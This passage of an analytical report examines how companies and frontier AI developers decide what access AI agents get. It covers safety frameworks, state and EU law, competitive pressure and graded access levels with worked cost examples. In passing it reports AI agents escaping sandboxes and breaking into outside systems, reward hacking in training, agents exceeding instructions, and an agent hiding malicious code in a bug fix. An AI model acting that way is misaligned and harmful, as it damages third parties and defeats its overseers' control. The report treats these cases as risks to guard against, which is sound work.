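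OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) covers agents used only internally if they are significant and substantially more capable than earlier systems. The framework leaves OpenAI to judge whether an agent meets those conditions. It sets two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI requires safeguards to be "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external) and model misalignment ..." (quoted in Delaney et al.). A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

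Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) extends safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research. According to Delaney and colleagues, the framework describes "illustrative mitigations" for important internal deployments where a model might undermine human control. That wording leaves the choice of safeguards to Google. The framework assigns approval to an appropriate governance body rather than a named official.

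All three policies depend mainly on what a model can do, much less on which system an agent is about to change. They are useful for deciding whether a new model needs special safeguards, but give little help to an engineer who wants to know whether an approved model may delete jobs on a particular cluster. Less capable models can do serious damage there too.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of frontier models and have nearly identical text. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate risks from general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and a Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Delaney and colleagues identify the provisions that affect internal use.

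| Provision | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| SB 53, section 22757.12(a)(10); RAISE Act, section 1421.1(j) | Publish its approach to catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight |
| SB 53, section 22757.12(a)(4); RAISE Act, section 1421.1(d) | Explain how it reviews safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally |
| SB 53, section 22757.12(d); RAISE Act, section 1422.2 | Report on risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
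| SB 53, section 22757.13 | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within one day if somebody could soon die or be badly hurt |
| EU Code, Appendix 1.3.1 | Consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk |
| EU Code, Appendix 4.4 | Protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out or commit sabotage |
| EU Code, Measures 7.1 and 7.3 | Tell the European AI Office how it uses the model, including to build, oversee or test other models, and describe its security measures |
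| EU Code, Measure 9.3 | Report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no minimum standard of safety. A developer must write a plan, publish it with any necessary redactions and follow it, but the developer decides how strict the plan is. If the plan lets every engineer start agents with the engineer's own permissions, the company complies by doing so. A company could be in breach if it promises separate credentials for agents and doesn't provide them. So a vague plan is legally safer than a specific one, although it may look worse to customers and regulators.

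Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, separate from its legal compliance documents, so California may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in that policy.

SB 53 also covers only very serious harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The loss of PocketOS's database would fall far below either threshold. A corrupted grader might eventually contribute to a disaster, but it would be hard to trace a single incident back to a small change in training code. The law requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but doesn't require an audit.

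The EU rules go further because Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to mitigate the risks as well as describe them. The Act doesn't specify whether this includes risks from a provider's own internal use, but the Code of Practice defines "use" to include use by the company that signed it. The Code also requires protection against sabotage by models, which affects what an internal agent may access. It applies only to companies that sign it, and others have to show in another way that they comply with the Act.

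### The gaps, and one response

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how US and EU rules cover internal deployment. The scope of the rules is ambiguous, so an internal system may escape duties that would apply to a public product. Companies assess their systems at particular moments, but internal systems change continuously. Regulators also know much less than developers about what happens inside the company.

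The wording of the EU Act supports the point about scope, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly mention internal use. The ambiguity in those two laws is more about what counts as using a model "extensively" inside a company. An agent used by only a few employees could still have permission to change a grader.

Quarterly reports reduce the problem of outdated assessments but do not solve it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI took almost eight weeks after its staff first saw agents on the internet to connect them to the attack on Hugging Face. Either period could fit between two quarterly reports. A company can also give an existing model access to a new system in an afternoon, without changing the model in a way that would prompt another assessment.

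As a partial answer, Delaney and colleagues propose a common standard for developers' risk reports that would satisfy all three sets of rules and go beyond the legal minimum. The reports would cover the agents' uses and permissions. Developers would send details of their defences against dishonest staff to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing them could help an attacker. Regulators would learn more and could compare companies more easily, but they would still depend on what the developer had noticed and chosen to report. If a company had no record of an employee's agent having access, its report would omit that agent too.

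*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would add testing, auditing and embedded evaluators to risk assessments. Evaluators who can look at a developer's systems could address outsiders' lack of information more directly than written reports. The existing duties to report on internal use do not let regulators look at those systems.

### How ordinary companies can authorise agents

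An online shop that lets an agent change its customer table faces the same decision as a developer reviewing a frontier model before release. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, recommends that companies authorise each agent for a specific job. The company writes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which records what the agent may do, in which setting, under whose authority and on what evidence.

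For the shop, the profile would limit the task to splitting customers' names, and would identify the live table and the personal data in it. It would allow the agent to add and fill columns, require approval before the agent deletes the old column, and prohibit it from exporting the customer list. It would also specify the credential and logging that enforce those limits, and the rehearsal the agent must pass. Once the agent was running, the shop would add incidents and changes to the record. The profile would also list the people who had approved the work and when they had to approve it again.

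Under the playbook, the owner of the business process defines the job and remains accountable for the result. Engineers describe the agent's limits and build the controls, while people who know the work decide what performance is acceptable. Risk, compliance and legal staff approve the delegation. A project moves from design to deployment only after it meets preset conditions and receives the required approvals.

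Having a named owner helps after an incident. After Anthropic's models reached the internet during tests, Rep. Casar's office asked in its letter whether anyone had collected network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". A completed profile should contain the answer before the agent starts.

Employees often build agents without going through this process. The World Economic Forum would let small experiments stay informal until an agent begins to interact with company systems, operates across teams or takes actions with significant consequences. Many coding agents would meet that test immediately, because engineers start them with a login to company systems. Applying the rule strictly would end most inherited access, but it could also create so much paperwork that nobody would read it all. The playbook allows less detail for low-risk uses and treats a group of cooperating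 agents as one system for authorisation. It also recommends that companies eventually write profiles in a form that software can enforce.

When one agent starts another, the playbook gives the second agent only the permissions that appear in both agents' profiles. An agent that may only read a database therefore can't delete a table by asking a more powerful agent to do it. The rule doesn't help if the first agent already has too much access, so somebody still has to examine the login that an employee's agent starts with.

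This guidance comes from working groups, workshops and interviews with practitioners. It describes a workable decision process, but doesn't measure how many companies follow it or whether those that do have fewer accidents. Its main advantage over the frontier developers' policies is that companies authorise a particular use of an agent, so the same model can have different permissions in different jobs.

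The approach also requires new approval when the model, its access or its setting changes materially. This would be a heavy burden for a frontier developer, which may put a new model behind hundreds of existing agents at once. But if the developer relied on the old approvals, the new model would get every permission approved for its predecessor.

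## Commercial and competitive pressure on the decision

Reapproving hundreds of agents each time a new model arrives takes staff time, and the company gets less work out of the new model until the reapprovals are finished. Every limit on access has a downside like this. The company feels it immediately, while the accident that the limit prevents might never have happened, or might have hurt somebody else.

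### What wider access buys

The most obvious gain from giving agents more access is that work doesn't wait for a person. If a repair needs twenty approvals and each request sits for fifteen minutes before anyone looks at it, the waiting adds five hours. In one real case, Claude repaired Anthropic's training cluster in hours instead of days, though that comparison is Anthropic's own estimate for an incident it chose to publish.

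Faster research is worth even more to a frontier developer, because it brings the next model sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On those figures, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's own judgement in August that the speed-up was less than twofold.

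Wider access can also reduce the number of staff each system needs. If agents restart failed jobs and apply routine upgrades, one engineer can look after several systems. None of the figures above measures that saving, and staff may spend some of the time saved on checking. In spring 2026 Anthropic was producing practice tasks for training its models faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to rule on each task that the automated checks flagged, and flags came in faster than staff could review them. The company also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

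These estimates don't isolate the benefit of access. An agent that is only allowed to propose code can still produce much of the speed-up in coding. Whoever grants access needs to know how much more the company would gain by letting the same agent merge the code or change the cluster itself. The public evidence on this is little more than cases like the cluster repair.

### Why a company grants too much

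Suppose wider access is worth 10 to a company. Multiplying the damage from each possible accident by its probability and adding the results gives an expected damage of 6 to the company and 8 to other people, such as the owners of a website that an agent breaks into. The company counts only its own damage, so it comes out 4 ahead and grants the access. The total expected damage is 14, so everyone together is 4 worse off. If a court or a law made the company pay for more than half of the damage to others, it would refuse the access.

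The incentive to grant access grows when a rival has the same choice. If one company waits while the other goes ahead, the one that waits loses 5 to the other in customers and market position. Granting access now therefore leaves the company 9 better off than waiting, whatever the rival does. The company gets its 4 either way, and it also takes 5 from the rival if the rival waits, or avoids losing 5 if the rival goes ahead.

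| How much better off the company is if it grants access | It pays only for its own damage | It also pays for the damage to others |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 4 | −4 |
| A rival gains 5 if the company waits | 9 | 1 |

When it has a rival, the company grants the access even if it has to pay for all the harm that results. If both companies grant access on those terms, each loses 4, and both would have been better off waiting. But a company that waits while the other goes ahead loses 5. If a company loses enough by falling behind, liability alone can't stop a race, and the companies need an agreement or a law that binds them both. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between pacing within a company, which means putting safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, and pacing across the field, which needs coordination between companies and governments.

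In practice, access comes in degrees, and the same reasoning applies to each step. A company will keep widening access until it would lose more than it gains from the next step. By then, the steps may have been doing more harm than good overall for some time.

A company that doesn't pay for the damage its agent does to others also has less reason to buy safeguards against that damage. Suppose giving an agent access earns the company 4 and does 8 in damage to others, a combined loss of 4. Restricting the outside addresses the agent's machine can contact would cost the company 1 and cut the damage to 2, turning the combined loss into a gain of 1. But the company's own gain would fall from 4 to 3, so it would have no financial reason to install the restriction.

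Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. In spring 2026, its security effort concentrated on model weights, customer data and its own computing clusters. The company says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. A simple oversight would look the same from outside, so the case is only suggestive.

The evidence of pressure at OpenAI is more direct. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed executives months before the attack because they thought OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. This is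 one side's account, although the newspaper saw the messages.

### What caution has cost

Anthropic's largest known commitment of resources to caution was a security effort that began in April, before the July incidents. It took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features, which customers then had to go without. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If each of the 150 engineers was away for two months, the effort used 25 years of engineering time.

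Training had smaller setbacks. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model showed signs of earning rewards without doing the task properly. In April, it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of the tasks in use.

After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also suspended the riskier training tasks for several weeks, and some were still suspended at the end of August. Anthropic reports the burden of these measures in people and weeks, so it is hard to compare with the value of the access.

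OpenAI slowed model training after the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the company paused model testing for two weeks and put more money into AI systems that monitor agents under test. Some of its largest planned training runs were still on hold on 18 August, four weeks after it had linked its agents to the attack.

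More delays followed in September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing further cases of agents exceeding their instructions. A week later, OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

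Stopping the evaluation in late May, when OpenAI first saw models escaping their sandbox, would probably have been far less damaging than the Hugging Face breach. The company accepts that acting on earlier signals could have prevented the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). This is easier to judge in hindsight, because the staff who let the test continue knew what they would lose by stopping it but could not foresee the attack.

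Outside scrutiny also takes staff time. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that hosting evaluators inside a company may slow or displace other work. They suggest standard contracts and a dedicated liaison to reduce the burden.

### The pacing measures of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

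Anthropic had made two other decisions, which some press accounts conflated with the training delay. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch misuse. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its oversight, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The internal limit is the most relevant to production access, because it kept staff from using a stronger model everywhere before the controls were ready.

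The company had already assigned dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that more than 100 others are joining them, including several senior leaders from the teams that build the models.

A waiting period may have the most lasting effect on access of any measure. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic, after training a model that "advances the frontier", will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for models with significantly greater capabilities.

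A fourteen-day wait is much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic spent reviewing Mythos Preview before internal use. It gives staff time to run longer tests and read more of the results before the model can work on its successor. But the rule limits what staff may use the model for, and doesn't by itself determine which systems the model may reach. The wait as described would not stop an agent from repairing a billing database, because that isn't capabilities research. Agents running on the previous model can also keep changing training code during the wait.

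That continued research is also why forecasters expect modest delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development. The group estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the rapid progress the group expects, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five.

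Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their result is not independent confirmation because they used the same group's model.

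By these estimates, a limit on computing power would do much more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calculates that a 15% cap on the computing power used for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would gain about a year.

All these figures are uncertain, and they measure only how much later powerful AI arrives. Six weeks spent securing model weights could prevent a theft even if the work barely delays dangerous capabilities. For access decisions, a better measure of the 14-day wait would be how many serious faults staff find during it that a one-day review would have missed.

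The delay may still weaken Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and it is nearly half of a three-month lead. The delay would do less harm if rivals slowed down too. Hours after the essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*).

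Some readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) doubted that the pause was real. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a public promise makes an employee more likely to expose a sham. Both points are reasonable, and records of the company's computing use would help to settle the matter.

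### Anthropic's critics and its reasons

Days before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the central complaint was that the company warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters, where a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke.

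The critics have a good point about February. A promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic gave up the promise largely because of what its competitors might do. The six-week delay shows that the company will still slow down voluntarily, but it chose when to delay and for how long, and it can resume when it likes.

Amodei argues that stopping AI development altogether is infeasible, and also undesirable because the benefits are great and authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He believes a careful company at the frontier can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and sometimes for customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is his own account as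 Anthropic's chief executive, but the history by Charnock and colleagues provides some outside support. OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators after Anthropic had done so, although by then OpenAI had its own reasons to do so because of the Hugging Face attack.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued against stopping alone: if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic dropping out makes the world less safe. The argument holds if the numbers are right, but any developer can believe the same about itself. If all of them do, all will go ahead, and each can describe its decision as the safer one. Amodei partly concedes this, acknowledging that being ahead also speeds up the field.

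Lifland objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate one and, if that failed, have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Lifland and Amodei agree that there is a race and that rivals matter, but they disagree about how long it takes to make AI safe, and no experiment has settled that yet.

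According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, which is a reason not to suppress it entirely. That supports making rules for every developer, but it doesn't justify letting the least cautious one set the level of access for the rest.

### What pushes the other way

Companies would grant agents less access if they had to pay for more of the damage. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the state wins a large sum, other developers will have to count harm to outsiders among their own costs. The suit also gives companies a reason to take internal warnings seriously, since an ignored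 warning is good evidence that harm was foreseeable. But it could also make managers less willing to put warnings in writing.

Victims can ask for compensation directly. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and the agents' full records (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. A victim much smaller than the developer may have little leverage without going to court, and many victims would never learn whose agent had caused the damage.

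An incident also harms the company whose agents caused it. The weeks that OpenAI lost after July are part of the 6 in the example, and they may have changed its estimate of that number more than any lawsuit has. This pressure gives a company the most reason to prevent accidents that interrupt its own work, and little reason to prevent damage that nobody notices, such as a corrupted grader.

Customers can leave a developer they no longer trust, but they can't see what its internal agents are allowed to do. An online shop choosing between two models can compare their price and performance, but not how many of each developer's agents can delete training data. Reports by embedded evaluators could eventually provide that number.

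Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. Days earlier, the company had raised $81 billion in what Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, calls the largest initial public offering on record. One morning's trading is poor evidence of how investors viewed the delay, especially as rumours were circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. A company with that much new money can also afford a delay more easily than a smaller rival.

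So far, the pressure to widen access looks stronger than the pressure to limit it. Every engineer with a deadline feels it every day, while lawsuits and incidents are rare and slow. Anthropic's spring reassignment is the best evidence on the other side, because the company made a large sacrifice before any public incident forced it to.

Several things would show whether that is changing. One is whether Anthropic keeps its 14-day wait when a competitor releases a stronger model, since a rule that lasts only while the company is ahead does little to restrain a race. Another is how often managers grant access before a review is finished because a release date is close, which an embedded evaluator could count from internal records. Larsen and Dean propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures, which would show if a company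 had announced a pause without carrying it out. The outcome in California will also matter, especially the size of any payment relative to what OpenAI gained by letting its tests run.

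## Choosing the level of access for a task

A company that uses agents has to choose how much access to give each one for each task. The levels range from no access to permission to make changes that nobody can undo. The table applies these levels to the online shop whose agent splits customers' names into two columns.

| Access level | What the shop's agent may do | What it can still damage |
|---|---|---|
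| No access | Answer questions about text that an engineer pastes in | The work of anyone who follows bad advice |
| Read | Look at the customer table and the logs | Secrets and personal data, by leaking them; the live database's speed, if its searches are heavy |
| Propose a change | Write commands for an engineer to run | Whatever the commands affect, if the engineer misses a flaw |
| Make a change after approval | Run the commands once somebody approves them | The same, and more if the approval step fails |
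| Make a reversible change alone | Add and fill the new columns | Everything that relies on the data, until somebody restores it |
| Make an irreversible change alone | Delete the old column | Anything its credential can reach, permanently |

Even an agent with no access to a system can harm it, as the bad advice at Meta showed.

### What each level leaves exposed

An agent with "read-only" permissions can still leak the customer list if it can contact outside addresses. Fetching a web page counts as reading, but the agent can put a customer's details in the address it requests, and whoever runs the website receives them. An agent that can read files may also find a key in one of them, as Crane's agent did.

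*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. By default, agents get read-only permissions that exclude stored secrets, because an agent that can read secrets can quickly gain wider access.

Read-only access is still very useful. At the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in the United States, an agent went through two years of archived data on failing beam monitors, separated brief glitches from real faults and identified the units most in need of repair. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes this work and calls read-only diagnosis a useful boundary in its own right. The boundary isn't always clear, though. To trace an unwanted motion in the beam, an agent needed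 measurements that the facility doesn't normally store, so it configured and fired the trigger that captures them. Engineers who grant "read" access should check what each tool does to get its data.

An agent that may only propose a change has no credential for making it, so a person has to run the commands or merge the code. An agent that may act after approval already has the credential, so a fault in the approval step lets it act immediately. At either level, safety depends on a reviewer noticing what is wrong with the change. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix.

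Reversible changes can still cause an outage. In Kubernetes, an agent can set the number of running copies of a program to zero. Anyone can set the number back, but the program is unavailable until someone does. Podala Narasimha's sample policy lets agents change this number but not set it to zero, and it stops them from deleting running programs.

A higher step on the ladder gives the agent more freedom, but doesn't always put more at risk. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. An engineer's approval doesn't make a deleted column recoverable, so an approved deletion can do far more damage than an unapproved change to a table with a good backup.

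### Placing a task on the ladder

Five questions help determine how much access to grant for a task: whether anyone can undo the action, how far damage would spread, how quickly somebody would notice it, whether the agent reads text from outsiders, and whether the agent could obtain more access.

Undoing an action is often possible but takes time, money or effort. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how the oil company ExxonMobil grades its agents. They count committing code to a repository as reversible, because the repository keeps the earlier versions, and sending control commands to a chemical plant as irreversible. Safin and Balta point to cases in between, such as an official filing that can be withdrawn only through a formal cancellation or an appeal. It is therefore better to ask what undoing the action would take, and whether anyone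 has tried it.

Damage can also spread to systems that the undo command doesn't restore. One of ExxonMobil's agents finds gaps in sensor readings from drilling and can start jobs that fill them. Staff can reverse a bad job, but by then it may have corrupted other systems that use the data, without producing an obvious error. The damage can spread further at a frontier developer. Kwon and Casper warn that no single checkpoint captures the combined risk when an AI system can both modify code that other AI systems depend on and launch training runs.

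The time it takes to notice a fault matters because agents work quickly. An agent that makes 400 changes a week makes 80 in a working day, so a fault that takes a day to notice could affect all 80. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, proposes measuring "time-to-contain", the time from the start of an incident until a person or an automatic switch stops it. Companies would measure it in drills and report the slowest results as well as the typical ones.

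Text from outsiders can turn up in unexpected places. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a log line written by a program that an attacker controls. The shop's agent has the same problem because it reads names that customers typed, and a customer could have typed an instruction.

Podala Narasimha also cites a rule of thumb from Meta, based on an observation by the programmer Simon Willison, that serious harm usually requires an agent to combine untrusted text, access to something sensitive, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. The shop's agent has all three. The shop could remove the first two by showing the agent only the table's layout and invented names, then having an ordinary program run the code it writes.

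Dehghantanha's "privilege-escalation distance" is the fewest steps from untrusted input to a privileged action. Engineers count the steps on a map of which parts of a system can influence which others. In the Cline case there are three: from the bug report to the sorting agent, then to the build system, then to the publishing credentials. The measure helps engineers look for short routes, but by default it counts easy and hard steps equally. It also misses any route that isn't on the map, such as one through the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents used to get out of their sandbox.

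A single serious concern can be enough to lower the level of access an agent should have for a task. For example, agents should only propose changes to graders, not make them. An engineer can restore a grader's old code in a minute, which would justify unsupervised edits if reversibility were the only concern. But if a model has already trained with the bad version, undoing the damage means retraining the model.

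### How published schemes compare

Graded scales of automation are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. The levels for self-driving cars are a better-known example. Recent scales for agents look similar but grade different things, so similar labels can mean very different levels of access.

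*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role of the user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs every action. At the next three, the user is a collaborator, a consultant and then an approver, and at the highest, an observer who only monitors. The levels describe how closely the user supervises the agent, but not what the agent can access, so an agent that summarises new laws and one that deletes databases could both be at the observer level.

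Safin and Balta therefore add a separate scale for actions. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are reasoning about supplied text, using sandboxed tools, having read-only access, making easily reversed changes, and making changes that are hard to undo. They argue that an agent with less supervision should have a narrower range of actions, because people have fewer chances to correct its errors. Their diagram of this trade-off is a sketch, so a company can't use it to decide where to set the limit.

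Zheng and colleagues rate an agent's capability and its permissions separately, on five levels each. Capability sets the highest permission level an agent could receive, and the risks may justify a lower one. ExxonMobil runs both of the systems they describe one level below that maximum. One agent could find and fix gaps in drilling data by itself, but a person approves its consequential actions. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

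These are useful precedents for holding back a capable agent, though two examples from one company aren't enough to show whether doing so reduces accidents. ExxonMobil's middle permission level also covers both actions that need approval and reversible actions that may not need it, so an engineer can't tell from an agent's level whether it can act without asking. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates those two cases, but it has a single level for everything an agent may do alone within set bounds, reversible or not. Its highest level is for agents that may also delegate their authority to others.

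*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has the most detailed scheme, with twelve ranked classes of actions. Proposing a code change is in the fifth class, merging it in the sixth, moving money in the ninth, altering permissions or deploying to production in the eleventh, and creating other agents or granting them credentials in the twelfth. These classes are easier to turn into permissions than a description of the user's role. But where merged code goes live automatically, an agent with permission to merge can also deploy to production.

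One agent can also have different levels of access for different actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs in which, by default, agents can read freely and edit the user's own project without asking. They need confirmation to make riskier changes elsewhere and to submit any job, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) defines each level as a contract that lists the allowed tools, required evidence, approvals and budget. The World Economic Forum's authorisation profiles do something similar for each deployment, and also record whether each consequential action is reversible.

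### A worked example

In this illustrative example, an agent makes 400 changes a week to a live database, and each saves the company $60. One change in 10,000 destroys data. Each loss costs $2 million if the data is unrecoverable and $20,000 if staff can restore it.

The agent saves 400 × $60 = $24,000 a week. It makes 400 ÷ 10,000 = 0.04 destructive changes a week, or one every 25 weeks on average. If the data is unrecoverable, the expected loss is 0.04 × $2 million = $80,000 a week, far more than the saving. Backups that the agent can't reach reduce the expected loss to 0.04 × $20,000 = $800 a week. They have to be separate from the data, or a single request could delete both, as happened at PocketOS.

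Suppose the company has no such backups and requires approval for every change instead. Each review costs $30, so reviewing costs $12,000 a week. If we assume reviewers catch 70% of the destructive changes, the rest cost 0.3 × $80,000 = $24,000 a week. Those losses cancel the whole saving, so the company is behind by the $12,000 a week it spends on reviews.

| Arrangement | Saving per week | Cost of approval | Expected loss | Result |
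|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised, unrecoverable | $24,000 | $0 | $80,000 | −$56,000 |
| Approval, unrecoverable | $24,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | −$12,000 |
| Unsupervised, separate backups | $24,000 | $0 | $800 | +$23,200 |
| Approval and separate backups | $24,000 | $12,000 | $240 | +$11,760 |

The table leaves out the cost of the backups, but the company could spend up to $23,200 a week on them and still do no worse than without the agent. Once the backups are in place, approving every change is not worth the money, because $12,000 of reviewing prevents only $560 of expected loss.

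The break-even error rate is the saving from one change divided by the damage from one error. For an unsupervised agent working with data that can't be recovered, it is $60 ÷ $2 million, or about 1 in 33,000. The agent in the example makes errors more than three times as often. With approval, each change saves $30 after the cost of the review, and the average damage per error falls to $600,000, so the break-even rate is 1 in 20,000. With separate backups and no approval, it is $60 ÷ $20,000, or about 1 in 333, which is about thirty times the agent's error rate.

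### Where expected value misleads

This calculation requires an error rate, which usually nobody knows. If one change in 10,000 is destructive, the agent has about a two in three chance of destroying nothing in its first ten weeks. A manager could easily take those ten weeks as proof that the agent is safe, even though the unrecoverable arrangement loses $56,000 a week on average. Establishing an error rate this low takes much more evidence than ten weeks without a destructive change.

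The rate may also rise when the company installs a new model, or when an outsider plants an instruction in text that the agent reads. A successful attack could cause many destructive changes at once, and a record of honest mistakes is little help in estimating how likely that is.

Even when the error rate is known, a company can gain on average and still risk a loss it couldn't survive. At one error in 40,000, the unsupervised agent comes out $4,000 a week ahead on average, even if lost data can't be recovered. It also has about a 40% chance of destroying data within a year. A large company might accept that risk, but a company with $1 million in the bank couldn't pay for a $2 million loss that came before the savings had built up.

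Some losses have no obvious upper limit. Suppose a frontier developer guesses that one agent action in a billion leads to the theft of its model weights. If the theft would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $10 per action, so an action that saves $60 looks worthwhile. If it would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $1,000 per action, and the developer should not allow it. The decision depends on which figure the developer picks, and nobody has good evidence for either. The cost of corrupting a successor model's training is just as hard to estimate, because the successor may help to train the model after it.

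### Capping worst-case damage

A company can decide the largest loss it would accept and limit the agent's access so that the agent can't cause a larger one, instead of estimating the average loss. Podala Narasimha's design follows this approach by requiring every control to hold even if an attacker has completely taken over the agent, so nobody needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes.

If the company in the example set a cap of $20,000, separate backups would meet it. Without them, the company could divide the database into 100 parts and give the agent a credential for one part at a time. Destroying one part would cost about $20,000 if the damage were proportional. The agent could still destroy all the parts in turn unless somebody checked each one before giving it access to the next.

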